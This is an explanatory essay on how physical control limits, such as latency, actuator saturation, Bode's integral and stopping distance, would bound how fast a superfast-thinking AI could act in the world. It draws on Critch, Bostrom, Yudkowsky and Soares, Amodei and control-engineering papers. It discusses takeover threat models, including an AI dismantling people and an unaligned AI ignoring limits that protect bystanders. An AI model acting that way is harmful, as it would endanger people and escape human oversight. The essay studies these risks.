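# Physical control limits and how quickly an AI could act in the world

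## Fast thinking and slow matter: the question and the basic ideas

An artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips that switch far faster than neurons fire, so it may come to think many times faster than a person. To change anything outside its computers, it still has to work through motors, valves, vehicles and factories, which take time to move. Control engineering, the study of how to make machines follow commands reliably, explains much about how fast they can go. These speed limits matter for AI safety because people can stop a dangerous development only if they notice it in time. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival), Katja Grace and two colleagues compare the problem to stopping a car. The car travels some distance while the driver reacts and farther while the brakes work,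 so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react.

### The slow-motion argument

In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recommends introducing newcomers to the danger of AI with a slow-motion film of people on a railway platform as a train pulls in. The people hardly move. Critch then asks viewers to picture AI all over the world making "decisions and actions 10 million times faster than us" for a year, which would be ten million years for the AI. People would seem like plants or rocks to it, and it might take them apart for their materials with as little regard as people show for insects. Critch prefers this to telling a single disaster story, because listeners tend to think of a way to prevent that one disaster and then stop worrying. He had tried the argument on about thirty people, and those who saw the film spent longer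 coming up with ways things could go wrong. That is some evidence that the film persuades people, but not that the argument's picture of AI is accurate.

The idea is older than Critch's post. In a well-known passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the ten-thousand-fold mind could watch the cup sink toward the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

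"Several hours" is a slight overestimate. A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, and ten thousand times that is 75 minutes. In the passage, the mind spends this time reading, sleeping and placing an order. It does not catch the cup, because it would need a hand that could get there in 0.45 seconds, and thinking faster does not make a hand move faster. Bostrom was aware of this difficulty. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, such a mind might partly cope with the slowness of the world by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world.

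The size of the speed advantage is disputed. Critch's ten million appears to come from dividing a chip's clock rate (about a billion cycles a second) by the top firing rate of a typical neuron (about a hundred a second), as a commenter under his post suggested. That ratio compares hardware speeds rather than speeds of thought. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow a thousand switching steps for every neural spike and arrive at 10,000, which they offer as an illustration of what hardware permits, not a forecast. A forum post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, puts the figure for a brain-like design at a million, or a year of experience every thirty seconds. A commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated that dedicated chips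 could run one to two million times faster than a brain, but would take about 2,400 times the hardware that rumour then assigned to one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4. At the low end, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei assumes 10 to 100 times human speed for the "powerful AI" he expects, both in *Machines of Loving Grace* and in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Source | Thinking speed relative to a person | How long a one-metre fall would seem |
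|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10 to 100 times | 4.5 to 45 seconds |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 times | 75 minutes |
| *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* | 1 million times | 5 days |
| Critch | 10 million times | 52 days |

The film belongs near the top of this table. Another commenter calculated that it slows events about 26 times, because it was shot at 1,300 frames a second and is played back at 50.

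### The reply from the machinery

Critch wrote of "decisions and actions", but one commenter doubted that the actions would also be ten million times faster. Actuators (the motors and other devices that produce movement) tend to have a characteristic time-scale below which they are hard to control, and the speed of light limits how quickly signals can cross the Earth. Another commenter pointed out that engineers build existing machines for the loads they expect, so an AI that commandeered a drone could not make it fly a hundred times faster, even setting aside the force and power required. Critch's own wording leaves room for the objection. He describes the AI dismantling people "if you could just get started building" the machine that does it, and getting started on building things takes time.

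Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as worried about AI as anyone, accept the basic point. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they compare it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of a task and an AI thinks k times faster, the whole task speeds up by

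1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose half the time on a task goes to thinking and half to physical work, and only the thinking speeds up. An AI that thinks 100 times faster then finishes the task 1.98 times as fast, and one that thinks ten million times faster finishes it 2.00 times as fast. The disagreement about the figures in the table hardly matters for such tasks, because once thinking is fast enough, the physical work takes up nearly all the time.

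The formula holds f fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would stay fixed. A fast thinker, they argue, would use its spare time to shorten the slow part: it would skip tests whose results it could get from existing data, run others in parallel, and build faster equipment. They cite the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take fifteen years and which finished two years early. Improved methods did speed up the slow part, since most of the mapping happened in the last two years, but the project still needed the years of work before that, which limited the total saving to two years.

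Amodei takes a middle position. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because "the world only moves so fast": cells grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. In the long run, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles, though never around physical law. This seems the most defensible of the three views, but it leaves open how much the obstacles would slow an AI down, and for how long. A commenter on Critch's post told the sceptics that there probably is a bottleneck, but that somebody has to work out how big it is.

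### How a machine follows a command

Suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 20 metres a second. A sensor measures the actual speed, a computer compares it with the set speed and calculates how far to open the throttle, the engine pushes harder or less hard, and the sensor measures again. This repeated cycle of measuring, calculating and correcting is a feedback loop. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft, a robot arm or a reactor. The part that turns a command into force or motion is the actuator, here the throttle and engine together.

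Latency, written τ, is the time between an event and the first physical response to it. When the car reaches the foot of a hill, it starts to slow down. If the sensor takes 100 milliseconds to register the loss of speed, the computer takes 10 to choose a correction and the engine takes 300 to deliver it, τ is 410 milliseconds. An infinitely fast computer would reduce τ to 400 milliseconds.

Bandwidth is the highest frequency at which the loop can still correct errors. Engineers measure it in radians per second, and one cycle per second is 2π, or about 6.3, radians per second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second meets hills 500 metres apart every 25 seconds, or at about 0.25 radians per second. It meets ripples 20 metres apart once a second, or at about 6.3 radians per second. A cruise control with a bandwidth of 0.5 radians per second would correct for the hills but not usefully for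 the ripples, because each ripple would pass before the correction took effect.

An actuator is in saturation when it has reached its maximum force, speed, power or rate of change. When a simulated car meets a slope of 6 degrees, the throttle opens fully and the engine delivers barely more force than it needs to offset gravity. The car takes about 25 seconds to return to its set speed, and during that time the control loop is in effect broken, because no command can get more out of the engine. A simple controller adds up the error during the climb, so it then keeps the throttle open too long and the car overshoots its set speed. A better program eliminates the overshoot, but the car can still regain speed only as fast as the engine allows. A controller with advance information about the hill could also speed up before reaching it, so intelligence helps even though it doesn't remove the engine's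 limit.

A controller that tries to correct errors faster saturates its actuator sooner. In an example from the lecture slides of Goodwin, Graebe and Salgado (2000), who wrote a textbook on control design, the controller's first push against a sudden disturbance is about ten times as large as the steady push needed to cancel it. They conclude that a designer who wants to keep the actuator within its limits will generally have to cap the bandwidth, which is the commenter's remark about actuators in engineering terms.

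Force is only one of the limits on control. *Design Considerations*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Newcastle, also lists noise, outside disturbances, time delays, inherently unstable plants, and errors in the designer's model of the plant. A more intelligent controller could certainly have a better model, and it could probably extract more information from noisy measurements. But the hardware sets the delays and the maximum force, so to change those, an AI would have to design new hardware and get it built.

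Wear is the gradual loss of a machine's function through friction, fatigue and heat. A car driven up the same hill at full throttle every day will eventually need repairs and lose time to them, though the wear doesn't show after a single climb.

### One motion, one factory, all the machines

A limit on how fast a robot arm can move does not by itself limit how fast an AI could expand. An arm that places one part every two seconds places 43,200 a day if it never stops. A second arm doubles that number without either arm moving faster. A factory's output depends on how many machines it has, how many hours they run, and the speed of the slowest step on the line.

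The growth of the whole stock of machines is a different quantity again, because machines can help to build more machines. If each year's additions are proportional to the stock that already exists, the stock grows exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ e^(λt).

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is time and λ is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. If λ is 0.35 per year, a value chosen only for illustration, 1,000 robots double about every two years and become about 33,000 in ten.

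Suppose a rule forces every arm to work at half speed. If arm movements took up all the time needed to make a robot, λ would halve, the doubling time would rise to four years, and the fleet would need twenty years to reach 33,000. If arm movements took up only a fifth of that time, with the rest going to shipping, curing concrete and waiting for parts, the production cycle would lengthen by 20%. The doubling time would then rise to about 2.4 years, and the fleet would reach 33,000 after twelve years. In both cases the cap on motion slows the growth but does not stop it. Because arm movements take up so little of the time in the second case, making the arms ten times faster would only shorten the doubling time from 2.0 years to about 1.6.

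### What "safe" protects

Engineers often state a machine's limits as the fastest it can safely go, but "safely" can refer to protecting different things. A welding robot in a car factory, for example, slows down when a person comes near, to protect bystanders. It protects the product by moving the torch no faster than the metal can fuse properly. A cap on motor current protects the machine by keeping the gearbox from breaking. To keep the process stable, the designer also limits how sharply the controller reacts to errors, because beyond some point the corrections come too late and the arm starts to swing back and forth.

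A limit binds only an actor who cares about what it protects. An AI that is indifferent to people can ignore the rule about bystanders, and so can a well-meaning one if it runs a factory with nobody inside. Amodei similarly lists "constraints from humans", such as laws and the need to avoid hurting anyone, among the things that hold intelligence back. He notes that an aligned AI, one whose aims fit with people's, would not want to break these constraints, but he does not count on an unaligned one to respect them. The limits that protect the product and the machine can be traded for speed. Someone who can accept a few bad welds can weld faster, and someone with plenty of spare robot arms can run each one until it breaks, as long as replacements come quickly enough.

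Stability is much harder to give up, because an actor that loses control of a plant also loses the use of it. Some plants drift away from their target unless feedback constantly holds them there. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) warned in *Respect the unstable* that the limits on controlling such plants are fundamental, and that inadequate control of them has killed people. An AI that didn't care about those deaths would still have to respect the limits to keep an aircraft flying or a reactor running, and could disregard them only if it wanted a crash.

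## How delay and instability limit any controller

A feedback loop always acts on old information, because the plant (the system being controlled) changes between the sensor's measurement and the actuator's response. The harm depends on the loop's latency and, if the plant is unstable, on how fast it drifts when left alone. The formulas for these limits have no term for the controller's intelligence, though intelligence can change some of their inputs.

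### When a correction comes too late

Suppose gusts push a hovering drone back and forth, completing a cycle every two seconds. The controller measures the push at each moment and commands an equal push in the opposite direction, which takes effect after the latency τ. If τ is 0.1 seconds, the wind barely changes before the correction takes effect, and the correction removes about 70% of the disturbance. If τ is half a second, the correction reaches full strength just as the wind drops to zero, and the peak force on the drone is about 40% larger than with no controller. If τ is one second, the wind has reversed, so the correction pushes in the same direction as the wind and doubles the force on the drone.

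For a disturbance of frequency ω, this controller leaves a fraction

2 |sin(ωτ/2)|

of the original force. The fraction reaches 1, where correcting is no better than doing nothing, when ωτ is π/3, or about 1.05. Useful bandwidth therefore stops at roughly 1/τ. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, a set of lecture slides, gets the rule from the same calculation, and the course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* (single-input, single-output) reach it by a shorter approximation. Put in terms of time, a correction has to arrive within about a sixth of the disturbance's cycle to do any good.

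For the cruise control described earlier, the limit is about 2.4 radians per second, and an infinitely fast computer would raise it only to 2.5. The rule applies to any controller that reacts to what has already happened, including human overseers, but not to disturbances that a controller can foresee, such as gusts with a regular rhythm.

### Bode's integral

Keeping below 1/τ does not make correction free. In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published what amounts to a conservation law for feedback. Let S(ω) be the size of the error that a disturbance of frequency ω causes with the loop running, divided by the size it would cause without the loop. An S of 0.1 means that feedback cuts the error tenfold, and an S of 2 means that feedback doubles it. For a stable plant, one that settles down when left alone,

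∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0.

For an unstable plant with divergence rates p₁, p₂ and so on,

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …).

The theorem applies to linear loops, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response, if the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, and no choice of controller changes its total across all frequencies. Stein called this conserved quantity "dirt" because a designer who removes it at some frequencies has to add it at others. With an unstable plant, the total is positive, so the increases must outweigh the reductions.

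Cutting errors tenfold between 0 and 1 radian per second lowers the integral of their logarithm by ln 10, or 2.3, and an equal area must be added back by amplifying errors at other frequencies. If all the amplification falls between 1 and 2 radians per second, errors there become ten times larger. If it is spread evenly between 1 and 10, they become only 29% larger. Some theorists concluded that the integral hardly matters, because a designer can spread the amplification over an infinite range and make it negligible at every frequency. Stein replied that the loop would have to respond exactly as designed over that whole range, and hardware doesn't do that. Above some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, Ω, metal flexes, valves lag and computers sample too seldom, so all the amplification has to fit below it.

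A faster control loop can perform worse than a slower one. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe an example in *What's New is What's Old*: SORCE, a NASA satellite that measures the Sun's radiation. Its engineers first raised the bandwidth of the pointing loop about as far as normal safety margins allowed. Simulations showed that most of the remaining pointing error came from star tracker noise at frequencies where the loop amplified it. Halving the bandwidth made the pointing much better, and the satellite has flown with the slower loop.

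### Balancing a stick

Stein's main illustration is a stick balanced upright on the hand. If its mass sits at the top, it falls away from the vertical at the rate

p = √(g/L),

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L the length of the stick. A stick of 1 metre has a p of 3.1 per second, so a small lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. For a stick of 10 centimetres p is 9.9, and the lean doubles every 0.07 seconds.

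Bode's integral gives this plant a heap of size πp, which has to fit below Ω. The lowest possible heap is a flat one. If the loop amplifies errors by the same factor A at every frequency up to Ω, then Ω ln A = πp, and so

A = e^(πp/Ω).

This is the smallest error amplification that any linear controller can achieve with that hardware, even if its only task is to keep the stick up. Stein put a person's available bandwidth, with eyes, brain and arm together, at 10 to 15 radians per second. The table uses 12 for the person and 100 for a machine.

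| Stick | Person (Ω = 12) | Machine (Ω = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 m | 13 | 1.4 |

An amplification of 13 leaves the loop so close to instability that an error of about 7% in its response can drop the stick. That is why Stein could balance a long stick in front of a lecture audience but not a very short one. The machine's amplification would reach the person's 2.3 only with a stick of 1.4 centimetres. The shortest manageable length is inversely proportional to the square of the bandwidth Ω, so about eight times the bandwidth allows a stick about 70 times shorter. This gain comes from quick sensors and motors as much as from quick computing, and at any bandwidth some sticks are still too short to balance.

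### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, which Grumman built for the US Air Force, the research agency DARPA and NASA. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers chose this because a stable aircraft has a tail that pushes downward, which reduces lift and adds weight, and they wanted to reduce both effects at supersonic speed. Below the speed of sound, the centre of lift moves forward, which turned the mild instability they wanted into a severe one. The divergence rate reached 6 per second, about the same as for a one-foot stick balanced upright.

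Stein estimated Ω from the frequency limits of the aircraft's hardware. The motion sensors worked up to at least 120 radians per second, the airflow was predictable up to about 100, and the hydraulic actuators worked up to about 70. The flight computers sampled 80 times a second, which was enough to pass signals accurately up to 30 or 40. The fuselage began to bend at about 40. That made Ω about 40, for which the stick formula gives a minimum amplification of 1.6. The aircraft also had to suppress errors well at frequencies up to about 3 radians per second, which increases amplification at other frequencies, and Stein estimated that this raised the minimum to about 1.75.

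Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can absorb before it becomes unstable, with a full cycle counted as 360 degrees. Stein's best loop within these limits had a phase margin of 35 degrees. Several design teams had used the most advanced methods of the time, but none found a controller for the aircraft that met the requirement. They accepted that the limit was real only late in the project, after heated arguments. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) calculates a maximum of 36 degrees in a few lines of arithmetic and remarks that doing this sooner could have saved millions of dollars.

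The X-29 still made 374 test flights under a special exemption, without an accident. The integral allowed it to fly, but not with the normal safety margin, so an operator who cared less about margins could have gone further. Stein advised keeping Ω at least ten times p in later aircraft, which lowers the smallest amplification to about 1.4. All these figures assume motions small enough to keep the actuators within their limits. That condition failed when a prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989.

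### How much delay an unstable plant can bear

Instability sets a minimum bandwidth for the controller, and delay sets a maximum. As a rule of thumb, Schuster's slides and the SISO course notes recommend a bandwidth above 2p to stabilise a plant with an unstable pole p, while a latency of τ keeps the bandwidth below 1/τ. A loop can satisfy both only if pτ is less than a half. That allows a delay of up to 160 milliseconds for the 1-metre stick, 83 for the X-29 and 50 for the 10-centimetre stick. People balance metre-long sticks with about twice the permitted delay, so the rule marks the limit of comfortable control, and control is still possible beyond it. The exact point where control becomes impossible depends on whether the designer knows the delay.

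Suppose the delay is unknown. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (2007), Middleton and Miller consider a single linear time-invariant (LTI) controller, one that responds in proportion to its input and follows the same rule at all times. It has to keep the plant stable for every delay from zero up to τ. If the plant departs exponentially at a rate p, without oscillating (a real unstable pole, in the engineers' term), this is possible only when

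τ < 2/p.

The ceiling is 0.64 seconds for the 1-metre stick, 0.33 for a plant as unstable as the X-29 and 0.20 for the 10-centimetre stick. Middleton and Miller construct controllers that come arbitrarily close to 2/p for a plant that has one such pole and does not at first move the wrong way when pushed. They warn that these controllers may have very poor margins and are not for practical use.

This bound does not apply to controllers that change their rule over time, which can in theory cope with any range of delays. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist confirm this in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) and add that the exact limit for linear time-invariant (LTI) controllers was still an open problem for most other unstable plants.

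With a known, fixed delay there is no cut-off at 2/p, but the amplification of errors has a floor that rises exponentially. An error present now will have grown by a factor e^(pτ) before the first correction can reach it. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), Leong and Doyle give a short proof that the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least

e^(pτ),

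whatever the controller. Let T be the loop's overall response to measurement noise, written as a function of complex frequency. A loop that holds the plant steady must have T equal to exactly 1 at the complex frequency p. The delay contributes a factor e^(−pτ) at that point, so the rest of T has to contribute at least e^(pτ) to make up for it. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, the peak of a stable response over ordinary frequencies is never lower than its value at p. A delay shifts signals in time without shrinking them at ordinary frequencies, so it cannot bring the peak back down.

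Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay for this task, which puts the floor at 2.6 for the 1-metre stick and about 20 for the 10-centimetre stick. These are close to the 2.3 and 13 calculated from available bandwidth. The two formulas agree exactly when τ is π/Ω, which is 0.26 seconds for an Ω of 12. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, Åström's figure for a camera taking 50 pictures a second, the floors fall to 1.07 and 1.2.

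The controller also needs enough information. Uncertainty about the state of an unstable plant grows by a factor e^p every second, and the measurements have to shrink it again at least as fast. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2004), in *Effects of Time Delay on Feedback Stabilisation over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, cite a theorem by Nair and Evans for the minimum data rate R, which in bits per second is

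R > log₂(e) × (p₁ + p₂ + …), or about 1.44 times the sum of the divergence rates.

That is 4.5 bits per second for the 1-metre stick, 8.7 for the X-29 and 14 for the 10-centimetre stick. An ordinary telephone line carries thousands of times more, so this bound will rarely matter in practice. Delay on the same link is a much more serious limit. For a plant with one unstable pole, Braslavsky and colleagues show that delay multiplies the required signal-to-noise ratio by e^(2pτ), which is a factor of about 380 for the 10-centimetre stick with a delay of 0.3 seconds. If a distant data centre flew the X-29 with a total delay of 0.2 seconds, error amplification would be at least 3.3, whatever the capacity of the link. The part of an AI that stabilises such a machine would therefore have to run on board.

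### Whether a learning controller escapes

Bode proved his theorem for linear systems, but neural networks are nonlinear. Later work closes most of this gap by measuring how much information passes around the feedback loop. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) generalises Bode's integral to nonlinear systems. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), the information-theoretic bounds hold for any stabilising controller that is causal, meaning it uses only information that has already arrived, and the paper explicitly includes controllers that learn.

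Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested this in simulation. A cart had to keep a 1-metre pole upright for ten seconds using images from a camera in front of it. The experimenters hid the top of the pole, so the controller had to work from a lower point. Leong and Doyle had shown that this raises the floor. When someone watches a point at height L₀ on a light stick, the floor is multiplied by (q + p)/(q − p), where q = √(g/(L − L₀)). Watching the middle of the stick multiplies the floor by almost six. Readers can check this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks their view of the tip.

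Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error. It made up to 10,000 attempts and received a reward for each moment the pole stayed up. The table shows how often the pole stayed up for the full ten seconds.

| Height of the point watched | Exact readings | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% |
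| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern fits the theory, since noisier readings do more damage where the floor is higher. The bottom row, at 0.7 metres, is weaker evidence. The formula gives a floor of only about 3.7 there, and exact readings have no sensor noise to amplify, so the failure with exact readings probably reflects the learning method used in 2021 more than any theoretical limit. Learning also helped considerably within the limits. With exact readings at 0.8 metres, the learned controller always succeeded, while a conventional robust controller that relied on a linear model of the cart succeeded 26% of the time.

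### What intelligence buys

A better model of the plant can raise the available bandwidth, Ω. Stein's claim that Ω is a property of the hardware that no design method can change is slightly too strong, because his own list of causes includes uncertainty about how the plant behaves. The X-29's bending frequency changed with fuel load and manoeuvres, which made it hard to model. If an AI had tracked those changes perfectly, on a computer that sampled fast enough, the actuators would have set the limit, at about 70 radians per second. Repeating Stein's calculation with that figure gives a smallest amplification of about 1.4 and a phase margin of about 43 degrees, close to the 45 that the design teams could not reach. Beyond that point the valves and hydraulic fluid begin to matter, and then the air, so each further gain would need either new parts or knowledge that is harder to get.

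A controller can remove part of the harm that delay does by predicting how the plant will respond. The Smith predictor, which engineers have used since the late 1950s, simulates the plant without the delay and steers by the simulated output. It also compares the plant's real output with a delayed copy of the simulation to measure how far the plant has strayed from the model. The controller can then correct firmly without waiting to see each result, much as someone who knows a shower well turns the tap once instead of adjusting it until the water feels right.

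*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) combines a Smith predictor with a learned controller. It explains that if the model is perfect, the delay disappears from the equation that determines whether the loop is stable, but remains in the physical response, so the plant still moves late. Any mismatch between model and plant feeds back into the loop as an error. If the plant is unstable, the equations can look stable while an error grows inside the system. Engineers have since extended the method to unstable plants, as *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) describes. None of these versions helps with an unforeseen gust, whose effect still grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the controller first responds. A sensor that detects the gust before it arrives would help more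 than further calculation.

Delay hardly limits motion that is planned in advance. Schuster notes that a controller with advance information about its path can, in principle, follow it perfectly despite a delay. If a welding arm responds 50 milliseconds late, its controller can send every command 50 milliseconds early. Schuster mentions robotics and batch processing as natural uses, and much factory work is of this kind, so the 1/τ rule should slow a well-organised factory far less than it slows an aircraft in rough air. The advantage ends when the arm touches something that is out of its planned position, or when the plan requires more force than the motors can produce.

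When these methods run out, designers can only change the machine. Ruth and colleagues compared simulated airframes with divergence rates of 7.3 and 12.9 per second, using similar controllers and the same actuator and lag. The peak amplification rose from 2.3 to 2.9, and stabilising the second airframe left the designer no freedom to pursue other goals. They conclude that better control design cannot help at that point, and that the remedies are faster sampling, faster actuators and tighter limits on where the centre of gravity may lie.

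Åström adds that moving or adding sensors can change a plant's delays, but changing its divergence rate means redesigning the plant. His example is a rear-steered motorcycle that the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safer design. Nobody could ride it, because rear steering makes the machine respond the wrong way at first, and skill does not remove that. His slides also show a rear-steered bicycle with a different design that people can ride.

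The most thorough redesign is to make the plant stable. A stable plant tolerates any delay because its controller can safely do nothing. The builders of the X-29 accepted instability to gain efficiency, but an AI that needed aircraft quickly could add a tail for stability and accept higher fuel use. Lathes, conveyors and bolted-down robot arms mostly stay where they are when their controllers pause, so neither e^(πp/Ω) nor e^(pτ) restricts them. Those floors severely limit particular machines, such as rockets, agile aircraft, walking robots and some reactors, but probably limit industry as a whole only mildly.

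## How fast a robot can move before it cannot stop in time

A lathe or a bolted-down arm can wait while its controller thinks, but a vehicle or a drone keeps travelling until it brakes. Suppose a robot moves at speed v, detects obstacles up to a range R and brakes at a rate a. It covers a distance vτ during its latency and another v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop in time only if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ R.

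Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aτ)² + 2aR) − aτ.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation to cap the descent speed of a self-flying air taxi. The table applies the equation to a robot that sees 2 metres ahead and brakes at 10 m/s², then doubles the range, then the braking. Speeds are in metres per second.

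| Latency | R = 2 m, a = 10 m/s² | Range doubled | Braking doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.66 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 1 s | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 s | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 s | 5.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.015 s | 6.2 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| none | 6.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The benefit of cutting latency depends on how the latency compares with the time the robot needs to brake from its top speed, which is √(2R/a), or 0.63 seconds in the first column. When latency is much longer than that, the safe speed is roughly R/τ, so cutting latency to a tenth allows nearly ten times the speed, while better brakes barely help. When latency is much shorter, the safe speed is roughly √(2aR) − aτ, and cutting another 10 milliseconds adds only 0.1 m/s.

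A person falls between these extremes. Leong and Doyle took 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay for balancing a stick, which gives a limit of 4.0 m/s. A robot whose controller, sensors and brakes all responded instantly could go 58% faster than that. Only a longer range or stronger brakes would raise the limit further.

A better estimate of how hard a vehicle can brake can also let it move faster safely. Designers normally assume the worst case. Bansal and colleagues replace that assumption with a running estimate, which lets the air taxi descend faster when conditions allow.

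### Swerving instead of stopping

A robot that swerves doesn't have to slow down. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that flies toward a fixed obstacle, keeps its forward speed and moves aside in time. If it has to move a distance w sideways, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second, the highest safe speed is

v = R / (τ + 2√(w/a)).

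*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) uses this formula to compare the sensors that Falanga and colleagues studied. The comparison assumes a range of 2 metres, an acceleration of 10 m/s² and a distance of 0.8 metres to clear. A single ordinary camera with a latency of 26 milliseconds allows a speed of 3.38 m/s. An event camera, which reports changes at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, has a latency of 7 milliseconds and allows 3.49 m/s. Cutting the latency by almost three quarters therefore raises the allowed speed by 3%.

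The gain is larger for a more agile machine, because it spends less time moving aside. According to Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019), an event camera would raise the safe speed by about 12% on a drone with a thrust of 20 times its own weight. The most powerful drones of the time had a thrust of about 10 times their weight. The formula gives a similar gain, 14%, at an acceleration of 200 m/s².

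Range matters far more. At a latency of 15 milliseconds, extending the range from 2 to 8 metres raises the limit from 3.4 to 13.8 m/s. The motors would have to provide nearly twenty times the acceleration to achieve the same gain. The safe speed is proportional to range when the robot swerves, but only to the square root of range when it stops. If latency is negligible, the robot can therefore travel faster by relying on swerving once the range exceeds eight times the distance to clear, or 6.4 metres here.

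### What happened when drones flew

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) extended the formula to include the time a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) needs to tilt before it can push itself sideways. They tested three control programs on a simulated drone that first saw a pole 1.5 metres wide from 6 metres away. The slowest program took 65 milliseconds to turn a picture into a command, and the fastest, a neural network, took 10. Switching from the slowest program to the fastest raised the theoretical top speed only from 12.0 to 13.5 m/s. At 13.5 m/s, the drone spends 66 milliseconds waiting for a picture, 10 computing, 125 tilting and about 243 moving aside. Even if computing took no time, the limit would rise only to 13.8 m/s.

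All three programs fell well short of these limits. Each made ten attempts at every speed. In the easier version of the test, the simulator gave them perfect distance measurements, and all three succeeded up to 5 m/s. Above that speed the two conventional programs began to fail, one because its fixed library of movements had no sharp enough turn, and the other because it often commanded a stop too late. The neural network had no failures up to 7 m/s and succeeded 60% of the time at 10 m/s. With realistic, noisy distance measurements, the slowest program failed completely at 5 m/s, because it needed two or three pictures of an obstacle to register it.

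The same neural network flew a real drone through forests and over snowy mountains. It never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s, and it succeeded in eight of ten flights at 7 m/s and 60% of flights at 10 m/s. Earlier methods on comparable hardware had averaged at most 2.29 m/s in similar places. The paper attributes the gain to both lower latency and greater resistance to noise. Latency can explain only a small part of it, since the methods' theoretical speed limits differ by about an eighth. Most of the gain probably came from making better decisions with poor information. An intelligent controller can make a robot several times faster this way, until the robot approaches its hardware limit.

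By 2020, at least one drone could react fast enough to leave most of the available time for moving. The University of Zurich reported that its drone with event cameras avoided objects thrown at it more than 90% of the time, including a ball thrown from 3 metres away at 10 m/s, which would arrive in 0.3 seconds. The drone collected camera signals for 10 milliseconds and processed them in 3.5, leaving more than 95% of that time for everything else. Later, *EdgeFlowNet* (Pinnama Raju, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured motion across a whole camera image in about 10 milliseconds on a chip that draws only one watt. The small drone in that study dodged 93.75% of 48 objects, though people threw these more slowly, at 2.3 to 3.5 m/s.

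Mandaokar and Rinner put a radar on a 2-kilogram drone controlled by a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive hobby computer, and threw balls at it. Processing a radar frame took 14 milliseconds. The program tracked the ball for another 61 milliseconds (the median in indoor flights) before commanding a dodge, and the drone took 330 milliseconds to move out of the way. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s.

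An event camera is about four times faster per measurement, but at 14.6 m/s the ball travels only 15 centimetres in the time saved. The older event-camera drone dodged from about 3 metres, while the radar drone, when hovering outdoors, began its dodges from an average of 8 to 9.5 metres. In the study's formula for a head-on encounter, a range of 6 metres allows a closing speed of about 13 m/s. Removing the 75 milliseconds of processing and decision time would raise this to 16 m/s, while doubling the range instead would raise it to 28 m/s.

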